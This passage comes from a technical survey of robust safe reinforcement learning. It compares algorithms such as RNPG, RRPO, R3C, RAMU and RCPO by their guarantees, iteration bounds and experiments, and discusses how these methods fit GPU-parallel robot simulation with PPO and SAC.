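Here $L(\pi)$ is the objective written as a non-negative worst-case cost, for instance the gap between the highest possible reward and $\underline{J}(\pi)$, and $\kappa$ is a large constant that the designer fixes in advance. The algorithm tries to lower the constraint cost if the policy exceeds the budget by more than $L(\pi)/\kappa$, and otherwise tries to lower $L(\pi)$.

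Each iteration evaluates all the terms robustly, picks the largest and computes its $Q$ values under its worst model. It then updates every state separately:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a \mid s)\, e^{-\eta\, Q_t(s,a)},$$

with a step size $\eta$. Actions with a high worst-case cost lose probability, and no projection is necessary. At the end, the algorithm returns the best policy it has visited.

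The constant $\kappa$ determines how far the solution may exceed the budget. In the three-state example, $L = 9 - \underline{J} = 5.4 - 0.9q$. With $\kappa = 50$, the two terms are equal at $q \approx 0.12$, where the cost is about 0.11 over budget. With $\kappa = 500$, it is about 0.01 over. In general, any policy within budget has a score of at most $H/\kappa$, so the minimizer can exceed the budget by at most $H/\kappa$.

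Ganguly and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee of zero violation when the designer knows a feasibility margin $\xi$. The algorithm lowers the budget by $\xi$ and sets $\kappa = 2H/\xi$. The scaled objective then causes at most $\xi/2$ of overrun, and optimization error adds at most another $\xi/2$, so the policy stays within the original budget. The algorithm takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}\xi^{-2}$ iterations.

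However, this result requires the optimal policy itself to stay at least $\xi$ below the budget. If it does, small changes to it are also safe, so it is a local optimum of the robust problem without the constraint. The 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues proves that for $(s,a)$-rectangular sets every such local optimum is global, provided that every state has some chance of being the starting state. The budget then has no effect on the best achievable reward. The theorem for exact safety therefore doesn't cover problems where the budget is needed because the policy with the highest reward is unsafe.

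When the budget limits the reward, a weaker theorem applies. With $\kappa = 2H/\varepsilon$, the policy may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, and training takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ iterations. A designer can still get exact safety by setting the budget $\varepsilon$ lower, as Kitamura and colleagues suggest for EPIRC-PGS. The resulting policy is close to the best one for the lower budget, provided some policy meets that budget. In the three-state example none does, since no policy has a worst-case cost below 5.4.

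Both theorems require two further assumptions. The first is that some $\beta < 1$ satisfies $\gamma\, p(s' \mid s,a) \le \beta\, p_0(s' \mid s,a)$ for every plausible model $p$ and nominal model $p_0$. Ganguly and colleagues describe this as ruling out transitions that have zero probability under the nominal model, but it is much stricter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no transition probability in a plausible model can exceed its nominal value by more than about 1%, so a 10% chance of slipping could rise to at most 10.1%.

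The second assumption is that a single policy minimizes RNPG's objective from every starting state. Constrained problems can easily violate it, because a run that starts in a safe place has spare budget at a risky junction, while a run that starts somewhere dangerous may not.

RNPG's objective has the same form as the problem that the 2026 paper proves NP-hard. The paper doesn't discuss RNPG, but if both results are correct and P ≠ NP, these assumptions must exclude the hard cases.

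### Switching between reward and safety

After their duality-gap example, Ma and colleagues present rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO), an algorithm that uses no multiplier. It adapts CRPO, an earlier method for constrained problems without model uncertainty. Each CRPO step aims to improve the reward if all constraints hold to within a tolerance, and otherwise to reduce a cost whose constraint is violated. RRPO applies the same rule to worst-case values instead of nominal ones. Like RNPG, it avoids adding conflicting gradients and needs no outer search.

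Ma and colleagues prove that RRPO converges to a policy that is approximately optimal and feasible. They report that the number of iterations matches the best known lower bound for ordinary constrained learning if the uncertainty set is small enough. This condition limits the result, because the duality gap that motivated the algorithm can be tiny for such sets. In tests on a grid world and a task where a weak car has to climb a hill, RRPO met worst-case constraints that the original CRPO could break.

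Ganguly and colleagues dispute the approach, arguing that a robust version of CRPO may have no finite-time guarantee even with finitely many states. The two positions may be compatible, because Ma and colleagues attach regularity conditions to their theorem and claim the fast rate only for small sets.

### Drawing a policy at random

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the multiplier and enlarges the class of policies. The controller draws one policy from a list with fixed probabilities at the start of each run and follows it to the end. The paper defines the worst-case reward of such a mixture as the average of its members' worst-case rewards, and defines worst-case cost the same way. Both are then linear in the probabilities, which restores strong duality as long as some policy stays strictly within the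 budget. The one-time randomization that closed the gap in the service-machine example was a mixture of this kind.

The algorithm is a repeated game between two players. In each round, one player finds the best response to the current multiplier $\lambda$, which is the policy that maximizes worst-case reward minus $\lambda$ times worst-case cost. The other player adjusts $\lambda$ with a standard online method such as gradient descent. The algorithm then averages each player's choices so far, computes an upper and a lower estimate of the optimal value, and stops when the two estimates are close. Computing the upper estimate requires another best response, so each round contains two complete policy optimizations.

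Computing the best response is the hard step, because it involves a sum of two robust values, and the robust Bellman equation doesn't apply to that sum. Zhang and colleagues show that choosing the best action in each state separately does not, in general, produce the best response. They give an efficient method with a proof only for R-contamination sets, in which the adversary can send the system to any state with a fixed small probability. For other sets, the guarantee assumes one oracle that evaluates policies and another that improves them.

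Errors in these oracles can grow considerably. If each oracle's error is at most 0.001 per iteration and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the loss in the best response is about 30, and total rewards can reach 100.

Meeting the budget is also a weaker guarantee for a mixture than for a single policy, because the mixture only has to meet it on average across its policies. In the service-machine example, the optimal mixture provides enough service on average, but 55% of runs include none. The designer also has to store every policy in the mixture, which could mean 100 neural networks after 100 rounds of training.

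### How the bounds compare

The table shows how the number of iterations grows with the required accuracy, omitting all constants and using the natural logarithm. Zhang and colleagues state no rate of their own because the rate depends on the online method that updates the multiplier.

| Algorithm and claimed guarantee | Order | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNPG, known margin, no violation | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
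| RNPG, unknown margin, violation up to $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| EPIRC-PGS, violation up to $\varepsilon$ (withdrawn) | $\varepsilon^{-4}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 23,000 | 460 million |

Most of RNPG's apparent advantage comes from its first row, where the budget doesn't affect the best reward. For the same kind of guarantee, RNPG improves the dependence on $\varepsilon$ by only a logarithmic factor, though it also depends much less strongly on the other quantities.

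Those other quantities are so large that nobody runs the algorithms for as long as the bounds specify. The operation count that Kitamura and colleagues derived for EPIRC-PGS with a finite uncertainty set contains $H^{14}$, which is $10^{28}$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. RNPG's bound for a known margin contains $(1-\gamma)^{-2}(1-\beta)^{-2}$, which is at least $10^8$ for the same $\gamma$ because $\beta$ can't be smaller than $\gamma$.

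### Measured running times

Ganguly and colleagues timed both algorithms on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-14700 processor and no GPU. They stopped each after 1,000 policy updates, which for EPIRC-PGS meant 10 outer iterations of 100 inner steps. They timed RNPG only at $\gamma = 0.99$. All times are in seconds.

| Task | Size | RNPG, $\gamma = 0.99$ | EPIRC-PGS, $\gamma = 0.9$ | EPIRC-PGS, $\gamma = 0.99$ | EPIRC-PGS, $\gamma = 0.995$ |
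|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained river-swim (CRS) | 6 states, 2 actions | 48.6 | 190.5 | 228.7 | 290.2 |
| Garnet (random problem) | 15 states, 20 actions | 78.4 | 290.2 | 316.2 | 453.1 |
| Modified frozen lake | 4 × 4 grid, 4 actions | 160.3 | 453.7 | 561.5 | 620.1 |
| Garbage collector | 4 × 4 grid, 4 actions | 177.1 | 344.9 | 400.1 | 489.5 |

At the same discount factor, RNPG was 4.7 times as fast as EPIRC-PGS on CRS, where a swimmer moves between six islands and both reward and danger are greatest at the far end. On the garbage collector task it was 2.3 times as fast. Ganguly and colleagues report a sixfold speedup for CRS, but they compare RNPG at a discount factor of 0.99 with EPIRC-PGS at 0.995.

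They credit the speedup to removing the binary search and to the new update rule. But both algorithms made the same number of updates, so removing the search is unlikely to have reduced the number of robust evaluations. They also attribute EPIRC-PGS's slowdown at high discount factors to a longer binary search, but the search always had ten steps. Slower robust evaluation may partly explain the slowdown. The table compares the time per update in two implementations and doesn't show how long either needs to reach a given accuracy.

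RNPG also gave safer results. On CRS, it was the only algorithm to stay within the budget of 42, and EPIRC-PGS also broke the constraint on the garbage collector task. All the policies for Garnet and frozen lake were safe. RNPG used $\kappa = 50$ throughout, without using any knowledge of the margin.

These results are encouraging for a heuristic, but they do not test the theorem, because its bound requires far more than 1,000 updates and Ganguly and colleagues did not enforce the limit on how much a transition probability may rise. Even so, each RNPG update on CRS, a problem with six states and two actions, took about 49 milliseconds.

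### What the oracle hides

Robust evaluation accounts for most of the computation in a policy update. In these experiments, each evaluation ran up to 1,000 robust Bellman updates and then solved linear equations, one per state, to find the policy's values and visit frequencies under the worst model. The objective and the single constraint each need their own evaluation, so 1,000 policy updates require 2,000 evaluations and up to 2 million Bellman updates.

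Ganguly and colleagues also simplified the evaluation. They define a KL uncertainty set with a fixed radius, but in the tests they fixed $\alpha$ and used the closed form, because searching for $\alpha$ at every state and action took too much computation. The measured times therefore exclude that search.

Fixing $\alpha$ can also make the adversary very strong. The CRS experiments use $\alpha = 0.1$. If a next state has a nominal probability of 0.1 and leads to 1 unit more future cost than the alternative, the closed form multiplies its weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the state becomes almost certain. This change corresponds to a KL radius of about 2.3.

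The evaluator in these tests also reads the nominal probabilities from a table, whereas a physics simulator only produces samples. For common rectangular sets, Ganguly and colleagues put the number of samples per evaluation at order $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Multiplying this by the iteration counts gives $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples when the margin is known and $\varepsilon^{-6}$ when it is not. If we again ignore constants, these totals are 100 million and 1 trillion samples at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

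Sampling makes the evaluation noisy, which is a particular problem for a binary search because each decision permanently discards half of the remaining range. Kitamura and colleagues prove that if all errors stay below a fixed bound, the search adds at most about twice that bound to the final error, so Ganguly and colleagues go too far when they state that the search works only with perfect estimates. But sampling occasionally produces a large error. If noise makes the target of 3.94 look attainable in the three-state example, all later targets are higher still, and the search ends with a policy about 0.17 over budget. In RNPG, a wrong choice of the largest term affects only one small step.

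For problems too large for a table, Ganguly and colleagues built a version of RNPG with neural networks, in which a second network, the critic, estimates future cost. They also switched to a different uncertainty set. If the critic is linear, the worst case over this set equals the ordinary estimate under the nominal model plus a penalty proportional to the size of the critic's weights, so robust evaluation takes hardly more computation than ordinary evaluation. Ganguly and colleagues add a similar penalty for neural networks, which aren't linear, by analogy with the linear case.

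On cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, this version satisfied the constraint and the other methods tested, including a robust form of CRPO, did not. It also took much less time to train than an adapted form of EPIRC-PGS. But Ganguly and colleagues have no bound on the number of iterations it needs and leave that to future work.

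## What do the deep learning versions of robust safe training give up?

The exact methods need a table of states and transition probabilities, which isn't available for a robot in a physics simulator. Deep learning methods therefore replace the exact search for the worst model with something that needs less computation, such as a handful of simulators or a neural network that acts as the adversary.

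Most of these shortcuts make a policy look safer than it is. The worst-case cost is a maximum over the uncertainty set, and most models in the set have a lower cost, so an incomplete search tends to underestimate it and lower the multiplier when it should rise. In the three-state example, $a_1$ has a worst-case cost of 6.3 against a budget of 5.4. An adversary that has not yet moved away from the simulator's probabilities gives a cost of exactly 5.4, so $a_1$ appears to be safe.

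### An early algorithm that needs the probabilities

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) introduced the RCMDP framework and an algorithm for training a policy network. The algorithm uses a multiplier and ordinary gradient steps, but before each simulated step it computes the worst next-state distribution for the current state and action, then draws the next state from that distribution instead of the nominal one.

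The policy network can be any size, but this calculation requires the nominal probability of every possible next state, an $L_1$ ball around those probabilities, and an estimated value for each next state. It also protects against either the worst model for reward or the worst model for cost, but not both. Russel and colleagues argue that reward and cost come from the same run in reality, so the designer can pick one of these models and use it for both quantities. When the two models conflict, the policy is not protected against the worst case for the other quantity.

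Their uncertainty set also grows quickly with the number of states. If the designer has $n$ observed transitions for each of $SA$ state-action pairs, and $\delta$ is a confidence parameter, the radius is

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

With $n = 100$, as in the experiment, the radius grows to 2 before the number of states reaches 300. The $L_1$ distance between two distributions is at most 2, so a set with that radius contains every distribution, and the adversary can send the system to any state.

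Russel and colleagues tested the algorithm on one small problem, ordering stock to meet random demand. They reported returns but no constraint costs, and left continuous systems such as robots to future work.

### Taking the worst of a few simulators

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020), from DeepMind, introduced R3C, a method for continuous control that needs no probabilities. R3C replaces the uncertainty set with three altered copies of the simulator, for example with three different pole lengths in a pole-balancing task. It adds constraints to an earlier method from *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019). That earlier method had beaten non-robust training in nine simulated domains with altered physics.

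The policy acts only in the default simulator. At every step, however, R3C also applies the same action from the same state in each altered copy, and it stores all the resulting next states $s'_0, \dots, s'_3$. One critic network estimates future reward $V$ and another estimates future cost $V_c$. Their training targets are

$$r + \gamma \min_i V(s'_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c + \gamma \max_i V_c(s'_i).$$

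The policy update maximizes $V - \lambda V_c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ depends on the worst-case cost estimate. Each stored transition takes four simulator steps instead of one, and each critic evaluates four next states. In return, the inner problem reduces to picking the smallest or largest of four numbers.

Mankowitz and colleagues prove that these updates converge to fixed values for a given policy and multiplier when there are finitely many states. They do not prove that training finds a safe policy.

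Their experiments cover six tasks with a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each task has a constraint, such as a limit on joint velocity, and one altered physical parameter, such as torso length. After training, they tested each policy on nine or ten values of that parameter not used in training. The table gives averages over all tasks and test values for two underlying algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The excess is the average amount by which cost exceeded the budget, counting safe results as zero.

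| Worst case applied to | Return, D4PG | Excess, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Excess, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Protecting only the reward against altered physics made almost no difference to safety, so a robot that performs well under altered physics may still break its safety limits. R3C cut the excess over the budget nearly in half and also earned the highest return. But the budgets in the tasks that Mankowitz and colleagues describe in detail are 0.1 and 0.115, so the remaining excess is about as large as the budget.

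### How three simulators can miss the worst model

Kim and Sreenath (2026) point out in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that the worst model may lie between the sampled ones. Suppose a robot sways dangerously with a payload of 3 kg because the load then swings in time with its steps. Its cost could still be within the budget in simulators with payloads of 0, 2 and 4 kg. Extra simulators can close such gaps for one parameter, but not for many at once. With 12 uncertain parameters, trying just a low and a high value of each takes 4,096 simulators. Bossens (2023) similarly argues in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that R3C's small number of simulators limits its robustness.

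R3C also simulates only one step in each altered simulator, then continues from the default simulator's next state. A heavier torso barely changes a single step, but after 100 steps the robot may be leaning at an angle that it never reaches in the default simulator. The critic has no data from such states and must extrapolate. Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can satisfy the constraint in the default simulator but violate it in the altered ones, because R3C has only next states from the altered simulators, not full trajectories.

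The update is too strict in another respect. It picks the worst simulator afresh at every step, as under rectangularity, so it trains the policy as if the robot's torso could change length between steps. This may help explain why the robust policies stayed far below their budget in a walker task with varying thigh length. Mankowitz and colleagues say such solutions may be too conservative.

The case for R3C is empirical. In tests, it was safer on parameter values that it had never trained on. The R3C paper adds that engineers often know enough about their system to choose the training models well. Each test varied the same parameter as the training set, so the results support the method when the engineer has identified that parameter in advance, but they don't show what happens when something else changes.

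### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the extra simulators. Their method, RAMU, collects ordinary data from a single environment and then perturbs the recorded next states. If the system moved from $s$ to $s'$, a perturbed next state is

$$\tilde{s}' = s + (1+x)(s'-s),$$

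where each coordinate has its own $x$, drawn uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2 in their experiments. A recorded movement of 10 cm becomes one of between 8 and 12 cm.

RAMU draws five perturbed next states for each recorded transition, estimates the future cost from each, and sorts the estimates. It then takes a weighted average that gives higher costs more weight, using a risk measure called the Wang transform. With the paper's settings, the weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, from the highest cost to the lowest. If the five estimates are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, their plain average is 6, their maximum is 10, and RAMU's weighted average is 7.9. For rewards, RAMU sorts in the opposite order so that low rewards count most.

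The rest of the training algorithm stays the same. RAMU requires five critic evaluations instead of the usual one, plus a sort, but no adversary or extra simulator steps.

Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU's problem is equivalent to a robust one in which an adversary can make harmful perturbations more likely, within limits and separately for each state and action. The guarantee concerns the worst average that the adversary can produce, so the policy can still exceed the budget under a single harmful model if that model is rare enough. The guarantee also assumes exact values, which RAMU only approximates with five samples and a neural network.

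The guarantee also depends on the designer's choice of perturbations, as Queeney and Benosman note. Their formula rescales movements the system has already made. If a wheel never moves sideways in the data, no perturbed next state will include a sideways slip, because zero multiplied by any scaling factor is zero.

The RAMU experiments used five simulated tasks, again with a cart, a walker and a four-legged robot. Each episode had 1,000 steps, each step had a cost of 0 or 1, and the cost budget was 100. The table shows how often policies met the budget across altered test environments. Its rewards and costs are relative to those from safe training in the default simulator.

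| Training method | Policies within budget | Relative reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe training, default simulator | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with risk-averse weights | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter as in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
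| Adversary that interferes with actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Most of RAMU's gain came from the perturbations. Averaging over them without extra weight on bad outcomes raised the share of safe policies by 23 percentage points, and the risk-averse weights added another 6. The weights had a clearer effect on cost, which they lowered from 0.67 to 0.51.

Domain randomization did well only when it varied the parameter that later changed in the tests. RAMU was not told which parameter would change and still produced more safe policies, which is the strongest evidence in its favor. But one in five of its policies exceeded the budget, in test environments that Queeney and Benosman chose themselves.

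### Training a network as the adversary

Bossens kept the setting of Russel and colleagues but replaced their worst-case calculation with an adversary, a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a probability for every next state. Bossens first fits the adversary to the nominal model. During training, the adversary generates the next states, and gradient steps update the policy to raise $V - \lambda C$ and the adversary to lower it. A second multiplier penalizes the adversary for leaving the $L_1$ ball. The method therefore adds one network and one multiplier, and has no inner problem to solve at each step.

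The motivation for approximating the worst case is that an exact solution can make learning harder. If the critic wrongly rates one state as the worst, the exact solution immediately shifts probability towards that state for every action, and the training data change abruptly. A network that starts from the nominal model and changes gradually gives the policy time to learn the task first.

Bossens compared the methods on the stock-ordering problem and two grid worlds, subtracting 500 points from the return for each unit of cost over budget. In one grid world, where moves sometimes fail, training against the gradual adversary scored −77 and training without robustness scored −134. Training against the exact worst model for cost scored −200 because its policies never reached the goal. The exact methods did better on the other two tasks. On stock ordering, training against the exact worst model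 for the combined objective scored 32, while training against the gradual adversary scored −3,059. In the other grid world, where moves also sometimes fail, training against the exact worst model for cost scored −31 and training against the gradual adversary scored −48. The results support gradual training only for tasks where the full worst case prevents the policy from learning at all.

The method has two theoretical weaknesses. First, its single adversary minimizes the combined objective, which led to an unsafe action in the three-state example when the multiplier started too low. Bossens starts the multiplier at 50 for stock ordering and at 1 for the grid worlds. Second, the paper's theorems show that each network follows the gradient of its own objective, but not that the adversary ever reaches the worst model. If the policy changes faster than the adversary can adapt, the cost is measured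 on a model that was bad for an earlier policy.

The experiments are also far simpler than robotics problems. Both grid worlds have 25 cells, and a network that outputs one probability per state can't be applied directly to a continuous system.

### Predicting the adversary's strength

RAPO, Kim and Sreenath's 2026 method, also trains an adversarial network, but this network outputs a single number, $1/\alpha$, instead of a distribution. This number sets the adversary's strength in the KL formula. Ganguly and colleagues used a fixed $\alpha$ in their tests, whereas RAPO's network predicts it from the state and, optionally, the action.

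For each transition, RAPO draws several next states from a collection of simulators with different physical parameters, evaluates the critic at each, and puts the results into the formula. It also samples more often from the simulators where the current policy does badly, within a second KL limit. The policy update is ordinary PPO. Kim and Sreenath say that solving for $\alpha$ at each step is prohibitively slow, but their published algorithm still corrects the network's prediction by bisection, which repeatedly halves the search range. This search uses only a few sampled values, so it should take much less computation than a search over all states.

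Predicting $\alpha$ is safer than predicting the worst model. The formula takes the largest value over all $\alpha$, so any wrong $\alpha$ gives an estimate that is too low. In the slipping example with a KL radius of about 0.073, the correct $\alpha$ of 10 gives a worst-case value of 7.7, while 5 gives 7.2 and 20 gives 7.3. A poorly trained network makes the policy too cautious. Poor training of an adversary like the one Bossens uses causes the opposite error, a policy that is not cautious enough.

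Sampling weakens this advantage. If the robot slips with probability 0.1, five sampled next states will include no slip 59% of the time, and no choice of $\alpha$ can give weight to an outcome missing from the sample. On average, a small sample makes the estimate too optimistic.

Kim and Sreenath report that RAPO outperformed other robust methods, including in simulators with physics outside the training range. But RAPO optimizes only reward. A version with a cost budget would need a second prediction for the cost and would still have the difficulties with multipliers.

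### Changed physics, actions or observations

Adversarial training can protect against different kinds of change. RAPO perturbs the dynamics, meaning the way the system responds to an action. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does have a cost constraint, but it perturbs only the observations, through an attacker who tampers with the robot's sensor readings. The limit on each change rises with the size of the previous ones, so the attacker's changes can grow over time.

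TCRL does not train an attacker. It works out which actions the policy network could choose if its input changed within the allowed range, using mathematical bounds on the network's output. A cost critic then learns from the target

$$c + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} Q_c(s', a'),$$

where $\Omega(s')$ is the set of those actions. This adds one critic and a bound calculation, but no altered simulators. Xu and colleagues prove that the exact version of this recursion gives the highest cost that an attacker with a fixed limit can cause. Their formula for the training loss has a minimum in place of the maximum, which would give the lowest cost and is presumably a misprint.

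TCRL reportedly reduced cost under attack by a factor of up to 191 and raised reward by a factor of up to 1.34 across four tasks. Both are best-case figures, and neither measures performance under altered physics. A policy that ignores false readings can still fall on a slippery floor, where correct readings come too late for any action to help.

Robustness to one kind of change sometimes carries over to another. In Queeney and Benosman's comparison, one method trained with an adversary that replaced the policy's action with a harmful one in 5% of steps. In tests that changed the physics instead, 82% of the method's policies stayed within budget, slightly more than with RAMU. This is plausible because a harmful action can resemble a push or a weak motor. But the comparison covered five tasks, and no theorem connects the two kinds of robustness.

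### A robust trust-region step

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, tried to keep a guarantee for every policy during training, not just the final one. Their algorithm, robust constrained policy optimization (RCPO), builds on trust-region methods, which limit how much each update can change the policy so that estimates from the current policy stay roughly valid.

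Each RCPO update begins with two searches, one for the model with the lowest reward under the current policy and one for the model that is worst for the constraint. Both searches run many steps of gradient descent on the transition probabilities and project the result back into the uncertainty set. RCPO then collects trajectories under each of the two models. It uses the lowest-reward model to find the most promising new policy within a KL distance $\delta$ of the old one. Finally, it moves that policy by the smallest amount that satisfies an approximate version of the constraint under the other model.

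For neural networks, the last two steps reduce to a single gradient-based formula. The searches take the most computation. They also require a transition model with adjustable parameters, such as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, so an off-the-shelf physics simulator is not enough.

Sun and colleagues criticize the methods of Russel and Mankowitz as heuristics that evaluate the policy robustly but improve it with an ordinary update, which may not follow the true gradient. The objection fits R3C, which takes its values from the worst simulators but its states from the default one. It is less convincing for Russel and colleagues' algorithm, which also draws its states from the worst model it has computed. When a single model is the worst, the ordinary gradient under that model is the correct gradient of the worst-case value, and Kitamura and colleagues use this formula. The bigger problem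 with Russel and colleagues' algorithm is that it uses one model for both reward and cost, which RCPO avoids.

RCPO's own guarantee is weaker than its description suggests. Sun and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing improvement in the worst-case reward, but the theorem only limits how much this reward can fall in one update. If the current policy is safe, the possible loss is at least

$$\frac{2\sqrt{A}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}},$$

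where $A$ is the number of actions, and the full bound contains further terms. With four actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this comes to about 89,000, although the total reward can never exceed 100. To bring the figure down to 1, $\delta$ would have to be about $10^{-13}$, and training would barely move. The bound on constraint violation has the same form with a larger constant. Since both grow with the number of actions, they are infinite for continuous motor commands.

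The theorem also assumes that the searches come within a small error of the true worst models. Sun and colleagues say that a large enough neural network can satisfy this assumption in continuous problems. Even if such a network can represent the worst model, gradient descent may not find it.

RCPO did better in tests than its bounds would suggest. Sun and colleagues ran it on three small problems with KL uncertainty sets, each requiring a minimum amount of a useful quantity. RCPO met the requirement in a gambling task and a frozen-lake task, while PCPO (a similar method without robustness) and robust value iteration without a constraint did not. All three methods met it in the third problem, a chain of states.

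The continuous-control experiment trained neural networks on Point Gather, a simulated task in which a moving point collects objects under a safety constraint, and then added Gaussian noise to the environment. RCPO earned much more reward than two non-robust trust-region methods and satisfied the constraint. But random noise is a mild test for a method designed to withstand an adversary, because noise in different directions partly cancels out over a run, while a worst-case model pushes the system in the same harmful direction every time.

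## Which steps of robust methods do not fit massively parallel simulation?

A robust method can be slower than ordinary training because it does more calculations or because it must do them one after another. A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of identical small calculations in parallel, so ten times as many may take little extra time if none of them needs another's result. But if each calculation needs the previous one's result, the GPU must do them one at a time, leaving most of it idle.

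Computer scientists describe a computation by its work, which is the total number of calculations, and its depth, which is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the previous result. The published bounds for robust algorithms don't separate work and depth.

### One training iteration

Current pipelines keep the simulated robots, the policy and the training data in GPU memory. Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *mjlab*, describe an open-source framework in which one data object holds the state of thousands of independent simulated worlds, and a single call advances all of them. With such a simulator, a training iteration has five stages:

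1. The policy network reads the observations from all worlds and outputs an action for each.
2. The simulator advances every world by a few small physics steps.
3. The environment code computes the rewards, checks which robots have fallen or run out of time, and resets those worlds.
4. The first three stages repeat for a short rollout, typically 10 to 24 steps, and the results stay in GPU memory.
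5. The training algorithm, usually PPO, makes several gradient updates from the rollout and discards it.

The simulated worlds don't depend on one another, so the sequential depth of an iteration is set by the rollout length and the number of gradient updates. Adding robots doesn't increase it.

The GPU runs this loop fastest when every pass is identical. The mjlab framework records the sequence of GPU operations in a simulation step once and then replays it, so the GPU doesn't have to wait for the central processor (CPU) to launch each operation. MJX, a version of the MuJoCo physics simulator for GPUs and similar chips, uses a compiler that requires the size of every array in advance. Lim and Yoo (2026) keep these sizes fixed in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*. If a robot's episode ends early, their code freezes that world until its group's next scheduled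 reset. Lim and Yoo consider the faster execution worth the wasted computation.

Massively parallel simulation can run worlds with different physics. By default, all worlds in mjlab share one set of physical parameters. But when a user randomizes friction, for example, mjlab gives each world its own value and records the sequence of operations again.

### How fast the loop runs

Later work has followed the approach of *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (2021), by Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues. According to *Physical AI*, they used PPO to train thousands of simulated robots at once on increasingly difficult terrain, and the results transferred to hardware. Newer frameworks, including NVIDIA's Isaac Lab and MuJoCo Playground, which uses MJX, have extended the approach to many more robots and tasks. *Isaac Lab* (2025) and *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) both report training speed in environment steps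 per second.

| Task | Framework | Hardware | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm opens a drawer | Isaac Lab | 8 RTX Pro 6000 GPUs | over 1.6 million |
| Robot hand and arm lift an object | Isaac Lab | 8 RTX Pro 6000 GPUs | over 900,000 |
| Robot arm picks up a cube | MuJoCo Playground | 1 A100 GPU | about 140,000 |
| Robot hand turns a cube | MuJoCo Playground | 1 A100 GPU | about 76,000 |

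The table shows that a single GPU can produce on the order of 100,000 training steps per second. The tasks and hardware differ too much to rank the frameworks from these results.

At such speeds, complete training runs are short. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots to walk on rough ground, with random pushes and randomized physics, in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. On the same GPU model, As and colleagues ran PPO for 200 million steps in under an hour.

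Most of the speedup comes from faster simulation. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning for Keypoint Positioning* (2026) compared three complete PPO systems on the manipulation of cable-like objects. In the same time, MuJoCo Playground collected about 13 times as many interactions as a system that ran its simulation on the CPU. Another system sped up only the learning code and still needed far more time to reach a high success rate. But the systems differed in several ways, so the factor of 13 does not measure the effect of GPU physics alone.

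Even ordinary training has sequential work that a GPU can't speed up. On the drawer task in the Isaac Lab tests, a workstation with one consumer GPU and a fast CPU nearly matched a server with two professional GPUs. *Isaac Lab* attributes this mainly to parts of the physics and the main training loop that run on a single CPU core.

### Why PPO became the default

PPO learns only from data that the current policy has just collected, so it needs no store of old experience. Throwing away data after each update is a serious waste on a real robot, but it hardly matters in a simulator that produces 100,000 steps per second. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) attributes PPO's dominance to its stability and its ability to scale across thousands of environments. According to Seo and colleagues, PPO is often the only algorithm that widely used frameworks support, largely because it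 scales easily.

Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from each one many times. They need fewer simulator steps, but for years they did worse than PPO in massively parallel training. Sabatini and colleagues trace SAC's failures to three causes:

- Frameworks often declare a much wider range of actions than the robot needs, so early exploration is erratic.
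- Treating an episode that ends on a timer like a fall distorts the critic's estimates.
- On rough terrain, information about rewards spreads too slowly through the critic.

With these problems corrected and more cautious initial exploration, SAC matched PPO on seven different legged robots, using reward functions that other researchers had designed for PPO.

Seo and colleagues reported that tuned versions of the off-policy algorithms SAC and TD3 learned humanoid walking much faster than PPO. Other papers have the same goal, such as *WarpSAC* (2026), which includes tests in both Isaac Lab and MuJoCo Playground. According to *FastDSAC* (2026), some ways of stabilizing off-policy training need larger critics or more computation, which can use up the time saved.

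R3C and RAMU both modify the targets of a critic that learns from stored transitions, so they fit an off-policy pipeline more naturally than one built around PPO. The off-policy algorithms of Seo, Sabatini and their colleagues could therefore serve as a base for robust training, but they optimize reward alone and would still need a cost budget and an uncertainty set.

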